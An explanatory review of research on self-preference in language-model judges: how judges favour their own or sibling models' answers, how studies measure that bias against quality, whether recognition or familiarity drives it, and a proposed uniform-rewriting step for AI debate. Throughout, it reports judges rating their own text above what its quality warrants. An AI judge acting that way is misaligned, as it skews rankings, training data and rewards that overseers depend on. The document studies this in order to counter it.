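# Hiding which model wrote an argument to counter judge self-preference

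## What is judge self-preference, and how could rewriting counter it?

Judge self-preference is the tendency of a language model that grades texts (the judge) to favour texts it wrote itself. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. The judges' verdicts feed into public rankings of models, the choice of training data and the reward signal used to train new models, so self-preference distorts all three. One proposed remedy is uniform rewriting, in which another model, the rewriter, restates every text in the same style before the judge reads any of them, so that the wording no longer reveals which model wrote each one.

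### How a judge compares two texts

In the commonest format, pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question, two responses under neutral names such as "A" and "B", and an instruction to reply with one letter. Before a language model produces a word it assigns a probability to every word it might produce, so researchers can often read off how strongly the judge leaned as well as which way. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compute the score of response A as

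$$\text{score}_A = \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

A judge that gives "A" a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.36, with the rest spread over stray words, therefore scores A at 0.60.

Judges also tend to favour the answer in a particular position, so researchers ask for each verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers. Wataoka and colleagues average the two scores. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, discard any pair whose verdict changes with the order, which presumably removes many of the close calls.

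*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. Later experiments often replace the human with a language model, usually one weaker than the debaters.

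In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two debaters defend opposing answers to a question about a story. In each of three rounds, they write at the same time, at most 150 words each, and see only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. Only the debaters can read the story. The judge picks an answer after reading the transcript, in which a software tool has marked the quotations that match the story word for word.

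Two features of this set-up matter for authorship. First, the debaters may be copies of a single model, as in the experiments of Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Any preference the judge has for that model's writing then applies to both sides alike, so self-preference can tilt the result only when different models debate each other, which Khan and colleagues call cross-play. Second, the experimenter assigns each debater its conclusion.

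### Preferring a text and recognising it

A judge that picks its own answer may simply be right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate merit from bias with a small model. Let $\delta$ be the true quality of the judge's own response minus the quality of its rival, and let $b$ be the judge's bias towards its own response. The probability that the judge picks its own is then

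$$\sigma(\delta + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Self-preference in the strict sense is $b$, the extent to which a judge favours its own response beyond what the quality of the text justifies. If the two responses are equally good, $\delta$ is zero and an unbiased judge picks its own half the time. A bias of $b = 0.4$ raises that to about 60%.

Mahbub and Feng use "self-preference" more loosely, for any case in which the judge selects its own answer. They consider the choice harmless if the judge's answer is better, and call it harmful self-preference if the competing answer is objectively better. A researcher can establish the latter only where the question has a known right answer.

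A judge can also show family preference, which is extra support for text from other models by the same developer or in the same series. Barring a model from judging its own output would not prevent this. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates family preference from ordinary self-preference by never letting a judge see its own output. *Play Favorites* (2025) suggests that models with a common architecture or common training data may share an "evaluation lens", which could explain family preference.

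Self-recognition, which is separate from self-preference, is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. To measure both, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, show a model two summaries of a news article and ask which one it wrote. In a separate prompt, they show the same pair and ask which is better. They also test one summary at a time, with a yes-or-no question for recognition and a rating from one to five for preference.

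A model can show self-preference without self-recognition, or the reverse. One teacher may give an essay a higher grade because it resembles her own prose, with no idea who wrote it, while another may recognize a friend's handwriting and still grade fairly. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the same underlying model wrote and judged the text. They don't claim that the model has any notion of itself. They found signs that recognition contributes to preference, but the definitions don't require it to.

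### What gives an author away

An authorship cue is anything in or around a text that indicates which model wrote it. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) orders these cues from the surface of a text down to its meaning. It does this for attribution classifiers, which are programs that learn to identify a text's model. A classifier may well use cues that a judge ignores, but the ordering is still a good guide to what a rewriter has to deal with.

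The most superficial cue is a label. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, attached the phrases "your own selection" and "another language model" to the items their judges scored. Such labels can be removed without rewriting the text. Sometimes, though, the text itself contains a similar cue. Wataoka and colleagues reproduce a GPT-4 answer that opens with "As a language model AI" before listing some blue objects, and a rewriter would have to cut that phrase.

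Layout can also hint at which model wrote an argument, through headings, bold type, bullet points, and the length of the paragraphs and of the whole argument. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts ChatGPT answers that have a title and put the key points of a numbered list in bold with Claude answers in plain lists. These were 2024 models, and such habits can change between releases. A short script can strip the formatting, but length is harder to even out because an argument with five points needs more room than one with two.

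Besides layout, word choice and sentence habits can show which model wrote a text. Sun and colleagues list "certainly", "such as" and "overall" as typical of ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" as typical of Claude. Modarres and colleagues also count features that no reader would notice, such as how often particular sequences of nouns, verbs and prepositions occur. A rewriter can replace most of these habits with its own, which does no harm as long as both texts end up with the same ones. It has to leave names, figures, technical terms and quotations unchanged.

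The arguments a model typically makes are a deeper cue to its identity. Two models that defend the same answer may use different evidence, order it differently and add different caveats. Chae and colleagues isolated this kind of cue by having ten models each choose 20 items from a pool of 200 ready-made story ingredients. The models wrote no text, but their choices still had a recognisable signature. A faithful rewrite can perhaps rearrange an argument's points, but it cannot add or drop any without changing the argument.

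The conclusion is the hardest clue to authorship to remove, because a rewrite that keeps the meaning must also keep the conclusion. When models answer a question freely, it is a fair guess that the judge's model wrote the response that matches the judge's own view. In a debate, the experimenter assigns the conclusions, so they carry no information about the author, although they still matter to a judge with an opinion.

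### Three routes to a biased verdict

A cue to a text's authorship does harm only if it changes the judge's verdict. One way this can happen is that the judge recognizes a text as its own and rates it higher for that reason, whether or not the text is labeled.

Another is familiarity, meaning how predictable the text is to the judge. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ words,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i)\right)$$

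where $p(w_i)$ is the probability that the judge gives to each word in view of the question and the words before it. If every word has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; if every word has a probability of one tenth, it is 10. Low perplexity means high familiarity. Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges overrate familiar text because training rewards a model for making text predictable, so that unpredictable text tends to come from areas the model has seldom met and may not fully grasp. Nothing in this route depends on who wrote the text. A sibling model's phrasing can be just as familiar as the judge's own, which would produce family preference without any recognition.

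The last route is agreement, where the judge favours the text that shares its view on the question, whatever the wording. Mahbub and Feng call this shared belief. When a judge compares freely written answers, agreement is very hard to distinguish from self-preference, because the judge's own answer normally expresses its own view. In a debate, the judge favours the side it agrees with, whichever model argues it. Carro and colleagues expose this effect by asking each judge for its opinion before the debate begins.

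Recognition and familiarity overlap in practice, because a model's favourite phrase makes a text both easier to recognise and easier to predict. They can still be tested separately, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does so, along with testing text length as another possible cause.

Uniform rewriting can reduce the effect of recognition by removing layout and wording that the judge might recognize as its own. It can also reduce the effect of familiarity. Both texts are now in the rewriter's phrasing, so the gap in predictability should narrow, though it probably won't close because a claim the judge finds plausible is easier to predict in any words. Rewriting doesn't reduce the effect of agreement, because a rewrite that changed what the judge agrees or disagrees with would have changed the argument. One form of rewording that Mahbub and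 Feng tried even made the bias worse. They argue that removing self-preference completely would mean separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct, and that a more sensible aim is to stop it from relying too heavily on those beliefs.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. The wells of a coastal town have turned salty. Did over-pumping draw in seawater, or did salt leak from a new road-salt depot? Argument A comes from the same model as the judge and defends over-pumping:

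Over-pumping is the reason the wells turned salty. The depot may have added some salt, but the wells began to turn in March and the depot opened in May. Overall, the wells nearest the sea turned first, as over-pumping would predict.

Argument B, from another developer's model, defends the depot:

According to the laboratory report, the well water contains an anti-caking agent. Road salt has this agent and seawater does not. Pumping fell that year, according to the town's log.

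After uniform rewriting, A reads:

> The wells began to turn salty in March, two months before the depot opened. Those closest to the sea changed first, which fits over-pumping. The depot may have contributed some salt.

And B:

> A laboratory report shows that the well water contains an anti-caking agent found in road salt but not in seawater. The town's log shows that pumping fell that year.

The rewriter removed the title, the bullets and the bold type, along with "certainly", "overall", "based on" and "according to". It had to keep the laboratory report and the log, because cutting the whole phrase "according to the town's log" as a mannerism would have left a sourced claim without its source. It also moved A's concession about the depot from the beginning to the end, which changes the argument slightly and shows that style can't be cleanly separated from substance.

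Even after rewriting, a judge could notice that A reasons from timing and place and grants the other side a point, while B reasons from chemistry and records. If the judge's model habitually argues from timing, that is a cue that it wrote A. And if the judge already rated over-pumping the more likely cause before reading the arguments, rewriting them would not change that.

### The procedure step by step

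Panickssery and colleagues suggested hiding authorship to counter self-preference. The closest example of rewriting both texts comes from Chen and colleagues, who had one outside model, DeepSeek-V3, restate two competing models' responses in the same style. They used "attractive" and "humorous" styles. A plain style makes more sense for debate, and the method needs a few additions to handle a debate transcript.

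The experimenter first picks a rewriter that is neither the judge nor a debater, and preferably not from the same model family as any of them. When Mahbub and Feng replaced two words of an answer with synonyms, they also had a model outside their pool of judges choose the words, to avoid a bias against any judge. A script then removes names and formatting.

Next, the rewriter receives each debater's text with the same instructions: keep every claim, figure, source and expression of doubt, write plain paragraphs, and stay near the original length. Sending the texts separately is safer because it keeps the rewriter from moving points from one side to the other. The rewriter has to cover every round, keep each reply with the argument it answers, and leave verified quotations untouched. Rewriting after the last round lets the debaters argue against each other's actual words.

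The next step is to check that the paraphrase kept the original meaning. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) uses a filter that flags a paraphrase if it breaks off early, is a refusal, or falls outside 0.5 to 1.5 times the original length. The filter also flags a paraphrase if its similarity to the original is below 0.85, measured by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Because two texts can be similar overall but differ by one "not", another program tests samples for whether the original and the paraphrase each imply the other. Remarks such as "Here is a paraphrased version" are removed before the paraphrase is used.

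The judge sees the question and the two rewritten arguments under neutral labels, without the originals or the models' names. It chooses between them twice, once in each order. To measure the effect of rewriting, the experimenter also runs the same judge on the unlabelled originals and compares the verdicts. A judge unrelated to either debater serves as a control and reads both the originals and the rewrites. If its verdicts shift just as much, the rewriter has probably altered the quality of the arguments as well as hiding who made them.

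## How strong is the preference once answer quality is accounted for?

A judge that usually picks its own answers may write better ones. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, compared its answers to everyday requests with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and chose its own 52.3% of the time. Llama judged the same pairs and chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, while a panel of three other models chose them 54.5% of the time. Qwen seems slightly biased toward its own answers when compared with Llama, but if the panel was right, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama was biased toward its own.

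A low win rate for a judge's own answers doesn't show that the judge is fair, either. If its answers are poor, a biased judge will still reject them in most comparisons, but in fewer than it should.

To isolate the bias, researchers need to know how a fair judge would have voted. They can't observe this, so they estimate it from an outside panel's verdict, the judge's own vote on another model's equally poor answer, or the rank that other judges give to the same text. The size of the bias they find depends heavily on which of these they use.

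### Measuring against an outside verdict

In the model of Chen and colleagues, a judge with bias $b$ picks its own response with probability $\sigma(\delta+b)$, where $\delta$ is the quality gap. A fair judge would pick the same response with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. Their measure, the DBG score, is the average difference between the two over all prompts $x$:

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\right]$$

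The DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives those same answers. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in the example above, it is 52.3 − 54.5, or −2.2 percentage points.

The same bias has a larger effect when the two responses are close in quality, so self-preference affects debates between well-matched models more than lopsided ones. A bias of $b = 0.4$ adds about ten percentage points to the judge's chance of picking its own response if the two responses are equally good. If the judge's response is much better ($\delta = 3$), the same bias raises that chance only from 95.3% to 96.8%.

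The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and decided by majority vote. As a check, Chen and colleagues asked people to compare 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. People preferred the larger model's answer in 63 pairs and the panel did so in 66, but the people and the panel agreed on only 74 of the pairs. The panel seems better at estimating an overall win rate than at judging a particular pair, and the DBG score needs only the win rate.

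By this measure, small judges are far more biased than large ones. Chen and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The smallest, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the one with 14 billion scored 2.1.

A judge that can't tell a good answer from a bad one can also get a score like 41.7. It will pick each answer about half the time, so if the panel gives the judge's answers a win rate of 8%, the DBG score is 42 points, even if the judge has no preference for its own work.

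*Play Favorites* reduces this problem by estimating how closely each judge follows human ratings. Its regression predicts a judge's score for an answer from the human score, the judge's general leniency and its sensitivity to quality. It adds one term for the judge's own answers and another for answers by related models. A judge that barely distinguishes good answers from bad gets a low sensitivity, so the regression doesn't count that weakness as self-preference.

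The data cover 5,364 answers by nine models, and three people rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

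*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) also compares judges with people, using 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of twelve combinations of a judge and an author from the same family, some of them the same model, the judge favoured the author by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points more than people and unrelated judges did. The exceptions don't follow a simple pattern. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own. The preference was largest for overall quality and naturalness, and smallest for safety. However, only one person labelled each pair, so we don't know how often a second person would have disagreed.

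### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A more direct way to separate favouritism from poor judging is to see how the same judge treats other models' mistakes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start with questions that the judge answered worse than a reference model. The judge compares its own inferior answer with the reference answer, and the researchers record $p_{\text{own}}$, the probability of a vote for its own. They then replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also did worse than the reference, repeat the comparison, and record $p_{\text{other}}$, the probability of a vote for the replacement. The preference specific to the judge's own answer is

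$$p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose a judge fails a maths problem, then gives its own wrong solution a 50% chance of being better than the correct one and another model's wrong solution a 48% chance. The 50% alone would overstate the judge's self-preference, because only two percentage points can come from the solution being its own. The rest arises because the judge can't do the problem.

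Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier experimental set-ups, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference, but about half of the individual results remained statistically distinguishable from zero. Judges with a negative difference also push the average up, so it is a poor guide to any one judge.

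The preference that remains varies widely across judges and tests. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.6% and other models' wrong answers 35.7%, a difference of −5.1 points, so it showed no sign of self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% and other models' wrong answers 42.7%. This 19.3-point preference is large but rests on only 50 questions. Of the eleven judges that took both tests, two kept a statistically clear preference on MATH500 and seven did on MMLU.

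Subtracting the baseline also reverses the finding about size. On the data released by Chen and colleagues, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, so it was guessing. The 14-billion-parameter model chose its own inferior answers only 24.9% of the time, and 9.2 points remained after subtracting the baseline. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 22.3% and 11.9 points. Larger judges choose their own inferior answers less often, but when they do, more of the error is specific to their own answers.

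Some of the comparison answers came from the judge's own family. A wrong answer by Qwen2.5-32B, for example, could serve as the comparison for Qwen2.5-72B. If the judge favours its relatives' answers as well as its own, the preference raises both terms of the formula and cancels out, so the baseline would hide it. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by leaving out answers from related models, which moved the average difference by about 0.3 percentage points. Family preference therefore can't explain much of the overall drop, though one family could still be strongly biased without changing the average much.

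A bigger worry is that two answers can both lose to the reference without being equally bad. The results for news summaries suggest that this happened. GPT-4's difference was −17.8 points on one set of articles and −22.8 on another, but the comparison summaries came from newer models, such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 may have preferred those summaries because they were better, in which case the negative figures don't show that it was free of self-preference.

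A judge may also favour its own answer because it agrees with the conclusion. If it believes that the answer to a question is C, its own wrong answer will be C, while another model's may be D. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only comparison answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's. Averaged over maths, code and MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B's preference fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, while Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Agreement with the conclusion therefore can't fully explain either judge's preference. This version of the test is also the most relevant to debate, where the experimenter assigns the conclusions.

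The same ambiguity affects *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in which Pombal, Rei and Martins had judges mark whether an answer met particular requirements. They divide the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming tests, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20. But 97% of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares two kinds of rare error. A model that misread a task while writing a program may also misread it again while judging. On requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas", the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1.

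In this work, self-preference was markedly worse when judges compared two answers than when they assessed each separately. Whatever the cause, this matters for debate because a debate judge has to compare answers.

### Keeping the text and changing the judge

Researchers can give the same text to several judges instead of looking for an equally good text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Every model answered 620 clinical questions that doctors practising in the United States had submitted to an online service. Each then saw all eight answers to each question, without names and in random order, and ranked them from best to worst.

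Their main measure compares the rank that a model's answer receives from outside judges with the rank it receives from the model itself. If $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, then

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

First place is rank 1, so a positive $D$ means the model places its own answer higher than the other seven judges do. Answer quality cancels out because all eight judges rank the same text.

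On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Since each answer had seven rivals, this is equivalent to a pairwise win rate about 17 percentage points higher.

The size of the preference varied a great deal between judges. The two columns of average places below are calculated from the differences and win rates that Ansari and colleagues report.

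| Judge | Average place from outside judges | Average place from itself | Difference | Rivals ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
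| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate for its own answers but only the fourth-largest difference, since outside judges also liked its answers best. Its difference is hard to interpret because outside judges already placed its answers second on average. It could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by nearly that much. The two Qwen models lost most comparisons, but both placed their own answers higher than the other judges did.

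Poor judging might explain part of the Qwen results. A judge that ranked the answers at random would put its own in position 4.5 on average, which would raise an answer that other judges place seventh. But random ranking would lower the answers of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and it would barely move those of GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore can't explain the positive differences for these four judges, which include the three largest in the table.

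The measure also slightly overstates how far a judge departs from a fair ranking, because the outside judges are biased too. Each ranks its own answer too high, which pushes the other answers down. If all eight judges were equally biased, the true lift would be seven-eighths of 1.22, or about 1.07 places.

When Ansari and colleagues removed the five grading criteria for 100 questions, the average difference was almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. The medical specialty made no clear difference either. In a separate run on 200 questions, the judges saw which model had written each answer. Self-preference fell by 0.094 places, from 1.24 to 1.15, whereas it should have grown if it depended on knowing the author. Hiding names, the simplest form of blinding, therefore leaves almost the whole effect in place.

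The same data may also show family preference. On average, judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues don't treat this as separate evidence because the average includes each judge's verdict on its own answer. But if judges favoured only their own answers, half of the verdicts in the average would show no lift, and the average would be roughly 0.6 places. A figure of 1.27 is hard to reach unless judges also favour the other model in their family. This inference is rough because there were only two models per family and one answer per question.

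No doctor has yet checked the rankings. The average of the seven outside judges is only an estimate of quality, and all seven could share a mistake that the eighth avoids. That might explain one judge's result, but it's unlikely that all eight are right about their own answers when the other seven are wrong.

### The same comparison for model families

Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favor answers from their own model family, using four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The judges never saw their own answers. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. If a judge chose different winners in the two orders, each answer received half a point of support.

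Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge $j$ gives to candidate family $c$. The obvious statistic compares a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three:

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c\neq f}P(f,c)$$

The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average support of 0.620. Each comparison is worth one point, so a judge's averages for the four families add up to 2.00. That leaves 1.38 for the other three families, an average of 0.46 each. The simplest measure of self-preference is the gap between 0.620 and 0.46, which is 0.160 and makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased.

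But Qwen's answers were also the best in the group, and the other judges preferred them too. Awuni and colleagues therefore keep the candidate family the same and compare the judges:

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)$$

The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average support of 0.620, while the other three judges gave them 0.544. The corrected preference is the difference, 0.076, which is less than half the uncorrected figure. For Yi, whose answers were the weakest, the correction raises the figure. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497 while the others gave them 0.421, so its corrected preference is also 0.076, compared with an uncorrected figure of −0.004 that would suggest no bias.

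All four families received more support from their own judge than from the others. The difference ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. It remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for length, similarity of style and, on a smaller set, the verdicts of human annotators.

Keeping the candidate the same doesn't remove every difference between judges. A judge that guesses gives every family about 0.5. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497, so its lift could come from failing to detect that they were weak. Guessing can't explain the result for Gemma. The other judges gave Gemma answers 0.459, and guessing could have raised that only to about 0.5, but the Gemma judge gave them 0.543.

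Besides guessing, a judge may favour an answer because of its position. When the answers were shown in the opposite order, judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Random inconsistency can't produce a rate above 50%, so the Gemma judge must have been following position, mostly choosing the first answer. Averaging the two orders stops position from favouring either family, but it also turns these cases into ties and discards any family preference in them. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the consistent verdicts, the average lift rose to 21.1 points. They don't offer this as a better estimate, since the selection changes which judges and questions count.

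#### How much of the lift goes with familiarity?

Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. The average log-probability per token (a word or part of one) was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for text from other families. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, meaning that judges on average assigned roughly twice the probability to each token in text from their own family.

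They then added this difference to a regression that predicts the judge's support. This reduced the coefficient for belonging to the same family by 61%, from 0.299 (about 35% higher odds of support) to 0.116 (about 12% higher odds).

The regression doesn't establish that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because coefficients in this kind of regression can shift when researchers add a variable that isn't part of the cause. A judge might also find an answer predictable because it makes points that the judge considers correct, and then prefer it for those points. The familiarity would then come from the content, and rewriting the answer in another style would leave much of it intact. Awuni and colleagues call the result descriptive and say that a proper test would change an answer's predictability while holding its quality constant.

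### Why the estimates disagree

Roytburg and colleagues attribute most apparent self-preference to poor judging, while Ansari and colleagues find a clear preference in all eight of their judges. Part of the difference comes from the models tested. Roytburg and colleagues used mostly open models from 2024, many of them small, and in their data larger judges tend to show more of their original preference after correcting for poor judging. One would therefore expect a stronger remaining preference in 2026 models.

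The correction's effect also varied by task. It removed 98.8% of the measured preference in maths, but 79.2% for everyday requests and 67.6% for questions that test truthfulness. Clinical questions are more like everyday requests because several answers can be medically sound while differing in detail, emphasis and sources. This leaves more room for the judge's preferences to affect its choice.

The controls matter most. Roytburg and colleagues vary the text but keep the same judge, which controls for errors that the judge would make about anyone's answer. Ansari and colleagues compare different judges on the same text. This controls for the quality of the answer but not for differences in taste between judges. For example, if a company trains its model to put the recommended dose first and the caveats last, that training probably shapes how the model judges answers as well as how it writes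 them. If so, the model will rank its own answers higher than other judges do, even without recognising them, and it would do the same for another model's answer in that form.

Whether this counts as bias depends partly on the question being answered. Chen and colleagues' formula assumes that each response has one true quality. That is reasonable for a maths problem, but two sensible judges of advice to a doctor may weigh brevity and completeness differently, and the ranks don't show which judge is right. Either way, a developer who uses its own model as the judge will get results that favour its own preferences.

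The experiment by Chae and colleagues suggests that the preference may come from how an answer is written. Models chose ready-made story ingredients, so the judges saw none of the models' own wording. At first, the judges seemed to favour their own selections, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, had the largest gap. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. Once Chae and colleagues had accounted for the quality of the selections and for two very lenient judges, no significant self-preference remained. This is encouraging for uniform rewriting if the preference disappeared because the wording was absent. But picking story ingredients also gives a model much less scope to show its habits than answering a question does, and the ten judges varied widely, so the absence of wording may not be the reason.

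None of these experiments had models argue for assigned sides before a judge, so the figures are only a rough guide to debate. A debater can point out an opponent's mistakes, which should make the judge rely less on taste. But the judge in a debate often knows less than the debaters, and may rely more on taste when uncertain. The experiment closest to a debate is a second one by Ansari and colleagues, in which the eight models interviewed simulated patients and then ranked one another's conversations. The judges placed their own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than outside judges did, about half the advantage they gave their own single answers. This preference didn't clearly change as the conversations grew from two turns to eight.

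## Do judges favour a text because they recognise it as their own?

In the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, judges favoured their own answers even though the answers carried no names. If recognition explains this, a judge must be able to tell its own text from a rival's by the text alone, and attributing a text to itself must make the judge rate it higher. Most experiments test only one of these conditions.

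### Where the hypothesis comes from

Panickssery and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small chat version of Llama 2, along with 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Both collections include human-written summaries, which are a single sentence for the BBC articles in one and three or four short highlights for the articles in the other. The models also summarised the articles, and the researchers matched the punctuation and capitalisation of the models' summaries to the human ones.

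GPT-4 correctly identified its own summary 73.5% of the time when shown it alongside one by another model or a person. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all did better than chance overall, but the human summaries were the easiest to rule out. Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Only the harder task of telling models' texts apart matters for a debate between two models.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a small set of examples, to pick their own summary out of a pair. Training on 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%, and training on one collection of articles also improved it on the other. Preference rose almost linearly with recognition. Mahbub and Feng later reported a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference.

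A linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference can arise even if recognition doesn't cause the preference. For example, the models may have identified their own summaries by their higher quality. But better writing can't explain the rise in self-preference, because when the judges compared summaries written before and after fine-tuning, their average preference for the newer ones was only 0.46.

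Any fine-tuning on pairs of summaries might have had the same effect. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues trained the models on unrelated tasks: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. These models' preference for their own summaries was still roughly what the line predicted from their recognition scores. That fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen if a model answered "which did you write?" and "which is better?" from a single impression of the two texts.

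Panickssery and colleagues also labelled the summaries with their sources, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the labels swapped. On the BBC articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection or for Llama 2.

They don't claim to have proved causation. They write that proof would take tools for tracing the mechanism inside a model, and no list of control tasks can rule out every common cause. Some possible common causes are compatible with the hypothesis. If a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, training it to notice wordiness will raise both its recognition and preference scores, but wordiness is then how it recognises itself.

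They also had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so some of the preference may have been deserved. It can't all have been, because the self-preference scores of two competing models added up to more than 1. If two models each prefer their own summary in 60% of the same pairs, they must both favour themselves in at least 20% of the pairs, where they can't both be right.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests that the correlation may instead arise because a model writes in a style it considers good. Panickssery and colleagues proposed paraphrasing a text until the model can't recognise it and checking whether the preference goes away, which would bear on this explanation.

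### Models that claim the best answer

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) adapted the security questions that companies use to check a customer's identity. Ten models each wrote questions meant to help them recognise their own answers. All ten then answered the questions without being told the purpose, and the researchers removed any answer that named a model or its developer. Each model then had to pick out its own answer from two, three or five.

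When Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick out their own answers, weaker models tended to choose stronger models' answers instead. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, which on its own would suggest recognition, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The ranking of models by how often their answers were chosen was roughly the same whichever model was choosing, and it resembled public rankings of ability, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The pattern was the same when the models were asked to choose the answer they preferred.

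This makes the linear relationship that Panickssery and colleagues found between self-recognition and self-preference harder to interpret. In their experiment too, the strongest model was best at recognising its own summaries, and the weaker ones had trouble distinguishing theirs from those of stronger models. If a model answers "which did you write?" by picking the better text, then recognition and preference measure the same thing and will rise together.

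On some security questions, models did pick out their own answers more than 90% of the time. When Davidson and colleagues read these answers, they often found a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting, all of which a rewriter would remove.

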